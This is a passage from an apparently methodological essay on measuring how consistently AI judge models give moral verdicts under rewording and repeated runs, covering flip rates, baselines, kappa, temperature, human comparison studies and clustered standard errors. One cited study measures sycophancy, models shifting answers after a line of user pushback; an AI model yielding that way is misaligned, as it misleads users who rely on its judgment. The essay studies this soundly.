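An excess flip rate of zero does not prove that wording had no effect. For example, the original prompt might give "at fault" in half of all runs and the reworded prompt in every run. Comparing one run of each prompt then has a 50% chance of showing a flip, but so does comparing two runs of the original, which is the repeat baseline. The excess is zero even though the rewording changed the answers from evenly split to unanimous.

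The excess can be negative. If the original prompt gives "at fault" in 60% of runs and the reworded prompt gives it in all of them, the flip rate is 40% and the baseline is 48%, so the excess is −8 points.

The trouble is that a flip depends on both prompts and the baseline on only one. If *q* stands for the verdict probabilities under the reworded prompt, the flip rate is 1 − Σ*pq*. The reworded prompt has a baseline of its own, 1 − Σ*q*², which is zero in both examples. Yorke therefore repeats every set of instructions and subtracts the average of the two baselines. In the first example, that average is 25% and the difference is 25 points. A little algebra shows why this works better:

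flip rate − average of the two baselines = ½ Σ(*p* − *q*)².

Apart from sampling noise, the right-hand side is never negative, and it is zero only when both prompts give every verdict the same probability. The equation assumes that the runs are independent.

Yorke's results depended heavily on the choice of baseline. Under one alternative set of instructions, the judge returned a verdict with no reasoning, and 41.6% of outcomes differed from those under the default instructions. The baseline was 21.2% for the default and 5.6% for the alternative. The excess was 20.5 points over the default's baseline, 36.0 over the alternative's, and 28.2 over the average of the two. A milder change told the judge that the requests concerned coding. Its excess over the average baseline was 3.8 points, with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 6.0. Over the default's baseline alone, the excess was 2.1 points and the interval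 included zero, so an evaluator who picks the baseline after seeing the results can choose whether to report an effect.

The excess flip rate, as defined at the start, subtracts only the original prompt's baseline. It is still useful for estimating how much *more* often readers will see a new verdict if they reword a question than if they repeat it. To judge whether the wording mattered, readers also need the reworded prompt's baseline.

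### Measuring the shift in the verdicts

With enough runs of both prompts, the evaluator can compare the two sets of verdicts directly. A standard measure is the total variation distance, which adds up the differences in probability for each verdict and halves the sum:

total variation distance = ½ Σ|*p* − *q*|.

The distance runs from 0, when the two prompts give identical proportions, to 1, when no verdict occurs under both prompts. Suppose the original prompt yields "at fault" in 50% of runs, "not at fault" in 30% and "either verdict is defensible" in 20%, and the reworded prompt yields 30%, 30% and 40%. The differences are 20, 0 and 20 points, and the distance is half their sum, or 0.20. This means 20% of the original runs would need a different verdict to match the reworded prompt's proportions. With only two verdicts, the distance is the size of the change in the "at fault" share.

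| Original | Reworded | Flip rate | Excess flip rate | Excess over the average of both baselines | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 50% | 0 points | 0 points | 0 |
| 50/50 | 100/0 | 50% | 0 points | 25 points | 0.50 |
| 60/40 | 100/0 | 40% | −8 points | 16 points | 0.40 |
| 95/5 | 95/5 | 9.5% | 0 points | 0 points | 0 |
| 95/5 | 5/95 | 90.5% | 81 points | 81 points | 0.90 |

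The first two rows have the same flip rate and the same excess flip rate, and only the last two columns distinguish them. With two verdicts, the excess over the average baseline is the square of the distance, so a shift of 20 percentage points in the model's leaning produces an excess of only 4 points. A small excess can therefore reflect a shift that users would care about.

Chance alone makes the distance positive. If an evaluator takes two batches of ten runs from the *same* 50/50 prompt, the average distance between the batches is about 0.18. For a 95/5 prompt, it is about 0.07. Contested scenarios would therefore appear to shift more than settled ones even if wording had no effect. Adding runs reduces the problem slowly, and with 50 runs in each batch the average distance for the 50/50 prompt is still about 0.08.

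To correct for this, the evaluator can pool the runs from both prompts, split them at random into two batches of the original sizes, and recalculate the distance, repeating the process about a thousand times. The average of these distances is what to expect from chance. This method needs many runs, so it suits a random subset of each group, perhaps 50 scenarios with 20 runs of each prompt. For the other scenarios, the excess over the average of both baselines is better because it is unbiased with only two runs of each prompt.

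### Agreement corrected for chance

Researchers often report Cohen's kappa alongside or instead of the share of verdicts that agree. Kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected if the two runs kept their overall proportions of each verdict but were otherwise unrelated:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The table shows two tests of 1,000 scenarios, each run twice. In both, 93% of verdicts agree.

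| | Balanced verdicts | One verdict takes 95% |
|---|---|---|
| "At fault" both times | 465 | 15 |
| "Not at fault" both times | 465 | 915 |
| Verdict changed | 70 | 70 |
| Agreement | 93% | 93% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.86 | 0.26 |

In the second test, the model blames the narrator in 50 scenarios on each run, but only 15 of those scenarios are the same in both runs. If the model blames a narrator on one run, there is a 70% chance that it won't on the next. The 93% agreement hides this because it consists almost entirely of repeated "not at fault" verdicts, while the low kappa correctly reflects the inconsistency.

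A low kappa can come from an inconsistent model or from a set of scenarios that mostly get the same verdict, and kappa alone doesn't show which. The verdict changed in 7% of scenarios in both tests. In an extreme case, a model might answer "not at fault" with 95% probability in every scenario. Its verdicts would agree across two runs 90.5% of the time, but its kappa would be zero. If it gave the same verdict every time, kappa would be undefined because the formula would divide zero by zero.

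This makes kappa a poor way to compare settled scenarios with contested ones. Suppose 99% of Model A's verdicts in the settled group are "not at fault", while its contested verdicts are evenly split. If repeats differed in 2% of settled cases and 38% of contested ones, kappa would be about 0 for the settled group and 0.24 for the contested group. Ranking the groups by kappa would make the contested verdicts look more reliable. Kappa also doesn't separate the effect of wording from ordinary variation, because it has no built-in repeat baseline.

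A baseline can be added, though, by running the same judge again unchanged. Yorke did this with GPT-4.1 and found a kappa of 0.763 between runs, using a version that gives more weight to larger disagreements. GPT-4.1's agreement with other judges was lower, at 0.549 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.435 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Yorke argues that these values should be compared with 0.763 rather than with perfect agreement, because GPT-4.1 did not agree perfectly even with itself. All the judges saw the same requests, so differences in the mix of scenarios are less of a concern than they would be in a comparison between groups.

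### How often people change their own verdicts

People also change their answers to the same moral question, mostly when the question is contested. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked volunteers from an online panel which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in characteristics such as how many years they stood to gain, how long they had waited and whether they supported elderly relatives. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs, and six pairs recurred across sessions. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their characteristics to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise.

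The researchers analysed 52 people in Study Two, the larger of the two experiments. On each of the three uncontroversial pairs, at least 99% of choices went to the same patient. On the three controversial pairs, the more popular patient received 53% to 72% of choices. Stability was 99.0% to 99.6% on the uncontroversial pairs and 85.8% to 87.9% on the controversial ones.

These are not flip rates. Boerstler and colleagues define stability as the share of occasions on which a person made whichever choice that person made more often, so it can't fall below 50%. If someone makes the usual choice 86% of the time, two of that person's answers will differ about 24% of the time. People varied a great deal, from 50% to 100% on the controversial pairs, and allowing for the reported spread gives a repeat baseline of roughly 17% to 20% on those pairs and 1% to 2% on the uncontroversial ones. (The abstract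 puts changed answers to controversial pairs at around 10–18% across both experiments. The scenario-by-scenario results imply 5–10% in the first and 12–14% in the second, and are safer to cite.)

Carelessness does not seem to explain the gap. Participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time. On the controversial pairs, they took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. The researchers also estimated how much weight each person gave to each characteristic, and found that people were less stable when the two patients scored nearly equal on that person's own weights. Similarly, the verdicts of Yorke's judge changed mostly near ties. The figures may overstate how consistent people are in general, however, because 30 of the 82 recruits answered too few questions to be included, and the researchers discarded any session in which someone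 failed an attention check.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, used harder cases and a longer gap. They gave 288 people six dilemmas, asking in each whether someone should sacrifice one life to save five, then asked again six to eight days later with the characters' names changed. Depending on the dilemma, 8% to 20% of participants moved from one side of a seven-point scale to the other, averaging 14%. Roughly another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint, so about a quarter changed their verdict if the midpoint, "neither", counts as a verdict.

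To check whether some of these people had sincerely changed their minds after thinking the matter over, the researchers asked 241 of them a third time. People who had reversed once were more likely to reverse again, which one would not expect if they had reached a new conclusion. Participants who reported changing their minds after reflection or discussion accounted for only about 19% of the reversals. The researchers acknowledge that some of the instability may be measurement error, since people may not take an invented dilemma as seriously as a real decision.

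Comparing these numbers directly with a model's is not a reliable way to tell which is steadier, because they come from different kinds of repetition. A person may remember last week's answer and stick to it to be consistent, whereas a model normally starts each separate run with no record of the previous one. A person's circumstances and mood also change between sessions, and they may have had a conversation in between. The kidney study changed the layout between presentations, so its figures include some effect of order that an exact repeat would exclude. And a human average covers many people, some of them perfectly stable, while a model's baseline describes a single system.

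*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) adds a requirement from psychological testing called measurement invariance. Before comparing the scores of people and models, researchers must show that the test works the same way for both. For example, choosing "probably wrong" over "definitely wrong" must reflect the same difference in judgment for both. None of the studies described here has shown this for moral verdicts.

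The human studies do offer a sense of proportion. A model that changes its verdict in 20% of repeats on contested scenarios is doing something careful people also do, so zero is an odd target for it. For a closer comparison, an evaluator can use the second verdicts that human raters gave when the labels were checked.

### Temperature and the need for repeats

Comparisons with people are also awkward because a developer can set a model's baseline almost at will by changing the temperature, *T*. A language model gives every possible next word a score, and the software divides the scores by *T* and then converts them into probabilities. Dividing by *T* raises the odds between any two words to the power 1/*T*.

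If a model answers in one word and chooses "at fault" 70% of the time at a temperature of 1, the odds of that answer are 7 to 3, or about 2.33.

| Temperature | Odds | Verdict probabilities | Repeat baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | 70/30 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 84/16 | 26% |
| 0.2 | 69 | 99/1 | 3% |
| 0 | – | 100/0 | 0% |

The model's underlying preference is the same in every row, so a baseline can't be interpreted without its temperature, and a flip rate at one temperature can't be meaningfully compared with a baseline at another. A model split exactly 50/50 stays there at any temperature above zero. The simple calculation doesn't apply when a model writes an explanation before its verdict, because temperature affects every word of the explanation, and a different explanation can lead to a different verdict.

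Verdicts can change even when the temperature is set to zero, as Yorke and Ayyagari both found. Willison (2025) quotes an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the batch size varies with demand. Batch size can alter the order of the arithmetic, which changes the rounding in the last digits. When two words are almost equally likely, this may change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards can then differ. Ayyagari regards such mechanisms as likely causes but did not isolate them.

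A longer answer gives these tiny differences more chances to change the result. In Yorke's experiment, the judge's baseline was 18% to 21% when it reasoned before its verdict and 2% to 7% when it returned only the verdict. The instructions also differed in other ways, so the reasoning may not fully explain the gap.

Evaluators who run a model on their own servers can eliminate this variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes server software that returns the same output for the same prompt but runs about 34% slower on average. The output stays the same even above temperature zero if the user fixes the seed, the number that determines the random choices.

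Repeats are still useful when a server is perfectly repeatable. At temperature zero on such a server, every baseline is zero, so the baseline cannot identify near ties like the earlier 52–48 example. Running the same prompt several times at an ordinary temperature reveals them, but each run needs a different seed because reusing one would reproduce the same answer.

Ordinary temperatures add noise. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 models score student essays at least three times each at a temperature of 0.7, with some repeats at zero, and attributes most of the variation between repeats to the temperature. Averaging repeated scores made them steadier but no more accurate. Taking the majority verdict of several runs has much the same effect. When verdicts split 70/30, a majority of five runs lowers the repeat baseline from 42% to 27%, but when they split 50/50, the baseline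 stays at 50%. Evaluators should test with a majority if the application uses one. Otherwise, it will only make the model look steadier than its users will find it.

The main test should therefore use the temperature of the intended application. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs for each judge, and five runs of the original prompt and of each variation is a sensible target here too. For 200 scenarios with four variations, that means 5,000 calls. If this is too expensive, running every prompt in every scenario twice is better than running only the original prompts ten times, because it gives a baseline for both sides of each comparison.

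The evaluator should mix repeats and variations in random order, so that a change at the provider partway through affects both equally. Providers may also store answers and return them when the same prompt arrives again. Ayyagari did not block this, and so treats the measured rates as lower bounds. If long explanations come back identical word for word at an ordinary temperature, they probably come from a stored answer or a fixed seed, and that baseline is too low to subtract.

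## Measures that show concentrated or cancelling changes

A group's excess flip rate does not show whether rewording pushes verdicts in one direction or both, or whether the flips come from a few scenarios or many.

### Changes that cancel

If a rewording makes a model start blaming the narrator in 50 scenarios and stop in 50 others, the total number of "at fault" verdicts stays the same.

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang and colleagues measured this kind of cancellation on ordinary benchmark questions. They added about 21,000 characters of invented words, made of random letters, before each question. They tested eight models on up to 500 questions from each of four datasets: MMLU-Pro (academic subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). Each model answered every question 20 times without the added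 text and 20 times with it, using each of ten different texts twice.

For each question, the researchers subtracted the accuracy without the added text from the average accuracy with it. They summarised these changes in three ways:

- The *signed mean change* is the average over all questions, with gains counted as positive and losses as negative.
- The *instability* is the average size of the change, ignoring its sign.
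- The *worst-tail degradation* is the average loss among the tenth of questions that lost the most.

Suppose accuracy on a ten-question test rises by 30 points on one question, falls by 30 on another and stays the same on the rest. The signed mean change is 0, the instability is 6 points and the worst-tail degradation is 30 points.

As with the total variation distance, chance alone makes the last two measures positive. To estimate how much chance contributes, the researchers randomly drew batches from the runs without added text, using one as the baseline and the others in place of the runs with added text. They calculated both measures on these batches, repeated the process 1,000 times and subtracted each measure's average from its observed value. The table gives the corrected results for two of the eight models, in percentage points.

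| | Accuracy without added text | Signed mean change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.5, GPQA | 63.8 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 12.9 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.5, SimpleQA | 50.0 | −0.9 | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Mistral Large 3, MMLU-Pro | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | 50.7 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
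| Mistral Large 3, Humanity's Last Exam | 5.1 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 12.2 |
| Mistral Large 3, SimpleQA | 28.7 | −1.8 | 9.6 | 51.6 |

On SimpleQA, the average accuracy of the two models changed by similar amounts, 0.9 and 1.8 points. But in the worst-affected tenth of questions, GPT-5.5 lost 11 points and Mistral Large 3 lost more than 51. The low figures for Humanity's Last Exam are weak evidence of consistency, because a model that answers almost no questions correctly has little accuracy to lose.

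Subtracting the full chance estimate is also a rough correction, because noise adds less to a large change than to a small one. As a check, the researchers used half of the runs to find the worst tenth of questions and the other half to measure the loss. On MMLU-Pro, the loss was 12.0 points for GPT-5.5 and 51.8 for Mistral Large 3, both slightly higher than the table's figures.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with paraphrases. It compared the result on each question's original wording with the most common result across all its wordings. GPT-4.1's accuracy on SimpleQA was only 0.10 points higher by the second method, yet the two results differed on 13.94% of questions. In the most extreme case, a small Qwen model on another dataset had the same accuracy by both methods, but the results differed on 23.12% of questions.

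Some of those differences left accuracy unchanged without cancelling each other out. The researchers graded SimpleQA answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and a move between the last two does not affect accuracy. The smallest Qwen model got almost nothing right by either method, so almost all of the 9.13% of its results that differed must be such moves. The same can happen with moral verdicts if the evaluator tracks only how often the model blames the narrator.

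An evaluator can apply the three measures to moral verdicts by replacing accuracy with the share of runs that return "at fault". The signed mean change shows whether a rewording makes the model harsher or more lenient overall. When there are only two possible verdicts, the instability is the average total variation distance. A contested scenario has no agreed "worse" direction, so the tail should contain the 10% of scenarios with the largest changes in either direction.

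### Ambiguous questions did not change more

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the added text had more effect on ambiguous questions, as it should if ambiguity makes answers fragile. They asked three judge models to flag every question that had several reasonable readings or lacked necessary information. Of the questions, 57.9% received no flags and 5.3% received flags from all three models. Across 1,690 questions, the number of flags had almost no correlation with the size or direction of the change in GPT-5.4's accuracy.

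The model's own uncertainty was a better predictor of how much accuracy changed. Uncertainty here is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the accuracy without added text, so it is highest for questions the model gets right half the time. Its correlation with the squared change in accuracy was 0.66 when the two quantities were calculated from some of the same runs, but chance variation in those runs affected both. With separate runs, the correlation fell to 0.21. Because both measurements were noisy, even a perfect relationship would have produced a correlation of only about 0.43, so the true association is probably stronger than 0.21 suggests. Uncertainty did not predict whether accuracy would rise or fall.

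These results may not carry over to contested scenarios, because the benchmark questions have right answers. The questions that the judges flagged are closer to underdescribed scenarios than to contested ones, since a question about euthanasia can be clear and still divide people. The changes in accuracy also had causes that moral scenarios mostly lack. On MMLU-Pro, calculation mistakes made up 61.6% of the errors that appeared in questions where GPT-5.4's accuracy fell sharply, and on SimpleQA, 96.0% were false factual claims. The study therefore doesn't refute the idea that verdicts change more where people disagree, but it does show that a plausible marker of difficulty can have no predictive value.

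Changes in accuracy on individual questions also differed from one model to another. On MMLU-Pro, these changes had an average correlation of 0.00 between models. Sampling noise doesn't explain this, since two halves of the same model's runs gave changes that correlated at 0.73 on average. However, the comparison between models used signed changes, so the same questions may be fragile in several models but move in different directions. Even so, an evaluator should not assume that a list of fragile scenarios from one model will hold for another.

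### Comparing paraphrases with one another

All three measures in *The Illusion of Robustness* average over the ten added texts before comparing the result with the baseline, so changes can also cancel within a single question. If one paraphrase raises a scenario's share of "at fault" verdicts from 50% to 90% and another lowers it to 10%, the average change is zero.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* avoids this problem with a stability score based on the differences between paraphrases. Suppose a model answers "at fault" in 90%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 30% of 100 runs on five paraphrases of one scenario. The score takes four steps:

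1. The mean is 60%. The paraphrases differ from it by 30, 20, 0, −20 and −30 points. As proportions, the squared differences add up to 0.26, and dividing by 4 (one less than the number of paraphrases) gives a variance of 0.065.
2. If all five paraphrases had the same true rate of 60%, sampling alone would produce a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 / 100 = 0.0024. Subtracting this leaves 0.0626. If the result were negative, the study would set it to zero.
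3. The largest possible variance for five rates is 0.30, which occurs when three are 100% and two are 0%, or the reverse. Dividing 0.0626 by 0.30 gives 0.209.
4. The square root of 0.209 is 0.46, and subtracting that from 1 gives a stability of 0.54.

| "At fault" rates for five paraphrases | Variance between paraphrases | Expected from sampling | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55%, 52%, 50%, 48%, 45% | 0.0015 | 0.0025 | 1.00 |
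| 90%, 80%, 60%, 40%, 30% | 0.0650 | 0.0024 | 0.54 |
| 100%, 100%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.3000 | 0.0024 | 0.00 |

The verdicts of the model in the first row are almost as random as a coin toss, but it gets a perfect score because they vary with the wording no more than chance would explain. The score should therefore be reported with a repeat baseline.

When there are only two possible verdicts, doubling the remaining variance gives how much more often two runs disagree on different paraphrases than on the same paraphrase. In the second row, the difference is about 12.5 percentage points, which most readers will find easier to interpret than a stability of 0.54.

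The correction in step 2 subtracts slightly too much when the paraphrases have different true rates. This hardly matters with 100 runs, but with five runs per paraphrase, the model in the last row would score 0.08 instead of 0. Evaluators can avoid this error by calculating *p*(1 − *p*)/(*n* − 1) for each paraphrase, where *n* is its number of runs, and subtracting the average.

In the study, each model played an AI agent that had to decide whether to take one action. In one scenario, the agent detects a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for a legal review. In another, it can recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a customer of a financial service asks about its data policy, and the agent can answer or just provide a link. The researchers wrote five paraphrases at each of five levels of stakes and ran each of the 25 prompts 100 times per model.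 They averaged the corrected variance over the five levels before taking the square root.

At the same level of stakes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the action up to 99 percentage points more often under one paraphrase than another. The largest difference was 97 points for GPT-5.4 and 46 for Mistral Large, the lowest of the nine models. Each figure is the largest across 15 combinations of scenario and stakes, so it is a poor guide to the model's typical behavior. But with 100 runs per prompt, gaps this large cannot be due to sampling noise.

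The study combines stability with three other scores:

- *Monotonicity* is high if the rate moves in only one direction as the stakes rise.
- *Decisiveness* is high if the rate is far from 50%.
- *Pareto viability* is high if the model takes the option that everyone involved prefers and the relevant authority permits, in versions of the scenario that have one.

The geometric mean of the four, averaged over the three scenarios, ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6. Averaging hid large differences here too. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.61 overall, but 0.99 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on the data policy.

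The decisiveness score mixes instability across repeated runs of the same prompt with instability across paraphrases. This weakens the study's claim, mentioned earlier, that most of the models contradicted themselves on the data-policy scenario when the prompt was repeated. The study calculates decisiveness from rates averaged over the five paraphrases, which can be near 50% even if the model never changes its verdict on any one of them. Llama 3.3's decisiveness of 0.15 implies that two runs on randomly chosen paraphrases would disagree about 43% of the time. Its stability of 0.59 implies that about 34 of those 43 percentage points come from repeating the same prompt and the rest from differences between the paraphrases. Most of Llama's instability on this scenario therefore came from repetition, though somewhat less than the study's description suggests.

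### Three displays of where the flips are

Estimating variances and distances requires many runs of each prompt, but an evaluator with fewer runs can still show how many scenarios flipped and how often. The table does this for the hypothetical Models A and B, with ten comparisons per scenario, each made with fresh runs of both prompts. Both models have an average flip rate of 9.3%, but Model A's flips are mostly on contested scenarios, while Model B is equally unstable on all scenarios.

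| Flips in ten comparisons | Model A, number of scenarios | Model B, number of scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 627 | 377 |
| 1 | 197 | 386 |
| 2 | 38 | 178 |
| 3 | 27 | 49 |
| 4 | 36 | 9 |
| 5 | 35 | 1 |
| 6 or more | 39 | 0 |
| **Share of scenarios with no flips** | 63% | 38% |
| **Share of all flips from the most unstable tenth** | 57% | 29% |

The first seven rows are a histogram of flips per scenario. Model B's counts fall quickly after one flip. Model A's also fall but rise again at four flips, which suggests that some scenarios behave differently from the rest. If the evaluator colors settled and contested scenarios differently, readers can see that the second peak consists almost entirely of contested ones.

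*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a distribution with two peaks. Two judge models repeatedly compared the same pairs of responses on 29 tasks, and both had an average flip rate of about 14%. Many tasks had no flips, while on others the verdict was close to a coin toss. Each judge had a flip rate above 20% on eight tasks. With only 29 tasks, the shape of the histogram is uncertain, but the 14% average describes neither kind of task well.

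A group with a high flip rate may not account for most of the flips. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured how one line of user pushback affected 11 models. The effect was several times larger where a model was nearly undecided. Yet in the most affected cases, about half of the total effect came from items on which the model was certain, presumably because there were many more of them. Evaluators should therefore publish each group's flip rate along with its share of all scenarios and its share of all flips.

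### Why too few runs make flips look concentrated

In the table for Models A and B, the most unstable tenth of scenarios appears to produce 29% of Model B's flips, even though every scenario has the same true flip rate under that model. Any tenth chosen in advance should produce about 10%. The figure is higher because the same comparisons are used to pick the group and to measure it, which is the mistake described earlier for grouping scenarios by the tested model's own uncertainty. The effect is stronger with fewer comparisons. The next table assumes a true flip rate of exactly 10% for every scenario.

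| Comparisons per scenario | Scenarios with no flips | Share of flips from the most unstable tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 100% |
| 5 | 59% | 38% |
| 10 | 35% | 28% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 18% |

If a model flips on a tenth of the scenarios and each scenario is compared only once, that tenth produces all the flips, even if the model is equally unstable on every scenario. Criminologists have the same problem when they claim that a few streets suffer most of a city's crime. Prieto Curiel (2019), in *Is crime concentrated or are we simply using the wrong metrics?*, tested common measures of concentration against a model in which crime is completely random, and found that most of them show only that crime is rare or that it fluctuates.

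*The Illusion of Robustness* reports that, on MMLU-Pro, the most improved tenth of questions and the most degraded tenth together accounted for 88.3% of the total absolute change. But its own estimates of chance imply a similar figure even if the added text had no effect. For GPT-5.5, chance alone produces an instability of 2.2 points and an average loss of 10.6 points in the worst tenth. That tenth contributes 10% of 10.6, or 1.06 points, to the 2.2. The most improved tenth should contribute about as much, which puts roughly 96% of the change in the two tails. The same calculation for all eight models combined gives about 95%. The share is this high because the models answer most questions either correctly every time or wrongly every time, so chance can change the accuracy only on the remaining few.

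The split-run results are better evidence that the changes were concentrated. The worst tenth of questions for Mistral Large 3, identified with half of the runs, lost 51.8 points in the other half. Those questions contributed about 5.2 of the model's 10.2 points of instability on the whole dataset before the correction for chance. Since the 10.2 includes some noise, they accounted for at least half of the real change. For GPT-5.5, the corresponding share was at least a quarter.

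An evaluator can use the same method for flips. With ten comparisons per scenario, the evaluator uses the first five to identify the most unstable tenth of scenarios and the other five to measure that tenth's share of the flips. The measured share then falls from 29% to the correct 10% for Model B, and from 57% to 46% for Model A, whose true share is 48%. Swapping the two halves and averaging the results makes better use of the data, as does averaging over many random splits.

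Each half needs its own runs of the original prompt, because if the two halves share a reference verdict, the split will fail to expose false concentration. Suppose a model gives its usual verdict 90% of the time in every scenario, whatever the wording, and the evaluator runs each original prompt only once. In a tenth of the scenarios, that run produces the unusual verdict, and about 90% of the later comparisons count as flips. In the rest, only about 10% do. That tenth then produces half of all flips, although all the scenarios are equally stable. Running more variations doesn't help, because they are all compared with the same single run.

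### When an average loses little

In some tests, breaking down the average adds very little. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari split the overall flip rate of judge models into two factors that multiply to give it. The *waver fraction* is the share of items on which ten identical runs were not unanimous, and the *conditional intensity* is the average flip rate on those items alone. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, the waver fraction was 12.5% and the conditional intensity was 39.6%, which gives an overall flip rate of about 4.9%.

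Ayyagari concludes that reporting the waver fraction and the conditional intensity separately helps readers interpret the flip rate but adds almost no information for comparing judges. Ayyagari had first argued that a single rate would hide differences between judges, but in the full results the average flip rate closely tracked the waver fraction. On AlpacaEval 2, another benchmark that compares pairs of responses, the flip rate was 0.24% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 9.71% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The conditional intensity was similar for both, at 35.1% and 40.3%, so nearly all of the fortyfold gap came from the share of items that wavered, which must have been about 0.7% for Haiku and 24% for Sonnet.

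The waver fraction and the conditional intensity both depend on the number of runs, so this comparison works only because every judge had ten. These measures also don't show which items wavered. Two judges could each waver on 12.5% of items with the same conditional intensity, even if one wavered mostly on contested items and the other on a random selection. Reporting settled and contested items separately would reveal the difference.

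An average may also be enough when the reader needs only a ranking or a total. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict on individual items, but it placed the same five models in the top five in all ten runs, because changes in opposite directions largely cancelled over hundreds of prompts. Similarly, Faghih and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on the original questions was close to its average accuracy across paraphrases, so the original accuracy remained a sound basis for comparing models. Cancellation helped in both cases because the reader wanted an overall score, but it doesn't help someone who relies on the verdict in a single scenario.

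The average flip rate hides little if the settled and contested rates are nearly equal. It also ranks models adequately on a fixed mix of scenarios if the contested rate is roughly the same multiple of the settled rate for every model. An evaluator has to calculate the group rates to check either condition, and if they are similar, publishing them takes one extra line in a table.

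## Intervals for each group and the table to publish

Group rates are estimates. A second evaluator who followed the same procedure would get somewhat different rates, and a 95% interval indicates how different they might be. If many evaluators repeated the whole test and each calculated a 95% interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. This holds only if the calculation allows for everything that would change from one test to the next.

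### What could have come out differently

The second evaluator would collect different scenarios, write different variations and get different answers even to the same prompts. They would also recruit different raters, who might put some scenarios in a different group.

The choice of scenarios adds no uncertainty to a claim about 150 particular contested scenarios, but it is usually the largest source of uncertainty in a claim about contested questions in general. NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of its 2026 guidance on statistical models, makes the same point about accuracy. Two models can differ significantly on a benchmark's fixed questions without differing significantly on the wider population of similar questions.

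The choice of variations is easier to overlook. Lucky and unlucky paraphrases average out over the group if the evaluator writes a new one for each scenario, but not if every scenario gets the same kinds of change, such as a third-person retelling. Suppose the evaluator uses ten kinds, and their average flip rates have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The choice of kinds alone then gives the overall average a standard error of 8/√10, or about 2.5 points, however many scenarios there are. The evaluator can ignore this error only by limiting the claim to the ten kinds tested.

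Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found a similar problem with judge models. Three judges classified 141 chatbot replies to hazardous requests as safe or unsafe, using five versions of the instructions and three temperatures, with eight repetitions. The judges agreed on most items, and the variation came from the roughly 6% that were borderline. Disagreement between judges about particular items made up 44% of the total variance, compared with about 4% for the wording of the instructions. Nominal 95% intervals that ignored these choices contained the right value only 80% of the time, while intervals that accounted for them did so 93% of the time. An evaluator who uses a judge model to read free-text verdicts should therefore have a second judge label at least a sample.

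Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, separated two of the sources. They made small changes to benchmark questions, such as typos and paraphrases, and recorded whether each answer was right. They then split the variance of the results:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question across wordings.

The second part made up about half the total for most open models and more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. But the researchers ran each prompt only once, so this part also includes ordinary variation between runs, and they call it an upper bound on the effect of wording.

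In contested scenarios, that bound can be very loose. Suppose a model answers "at fault" half the time, which gives a total variance of 0.25. Two wordings of the same scenario get different verdicts 45% of the time, and two runs of the same wording differ 38% of the time. With two possible verdicts, variance is half the rate of disagreement, so the variance within a scenario is 0.225. The single-run method would attribute all of this, 90% of the total, to wording. But 0.19 of it is variance between runs of the same wording, which leaves 0.035, or 14% of the total, for wording.

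Errors in grouping need different treatment because they shift the estimate rather than only adding noise. In the earlier comparison of rating schemes, groups based on three raters gave a contested flip rate of 21% when the true rate was 45%. An interval around that 21% would extend only about 4 points on either side, so it would miss the true rate. Recalculating the group rates with other cut-offs shows how much they depend on the grouping.

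### Ten comparisons on one scenario are not ten observations

In the invented test, Model A's contested group has 150 scenarios with ten comparisons each, and 45% of these 1,500 comparisons are flips. If they were all independent, the 95% interval would be

±1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 / 1,500) = ±2.5 percentage points.

This interval is too narrow, because comparisons on the same scenario tend to have the same result. If nine variations of the tea post have already changed the verdict, the tenth probably will too, so running it adds little information.

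Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences, for questions that belong together. Applied to flips, with each scenario as a cluster, it takes three steps:

1. Score each comparison 1 for a flip and 0 otherwise, and subtract the group's flip rate.
2. Add up the results within each scenario.
3. Square each scenario's total, add the squares, take the square root and divide by the number of comparisons.

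In symbols, with *n* comparisons, *y* as the score of one comparison and *ȳ* as the group's flip rate,

clustered standard error = (1/*n*) × √[ Σ over scenarios ( Σ within scenario (*y* − *ȳ*) )² ].

For a scenario with nine flips in ten comparisons, step 2 gives 9 × 0.55 − 0.45 = 4.5, which squares to 20.25. If we treat the comparisons as independent, we instead square each of the ten terms and then add them, which gives only 2.9.

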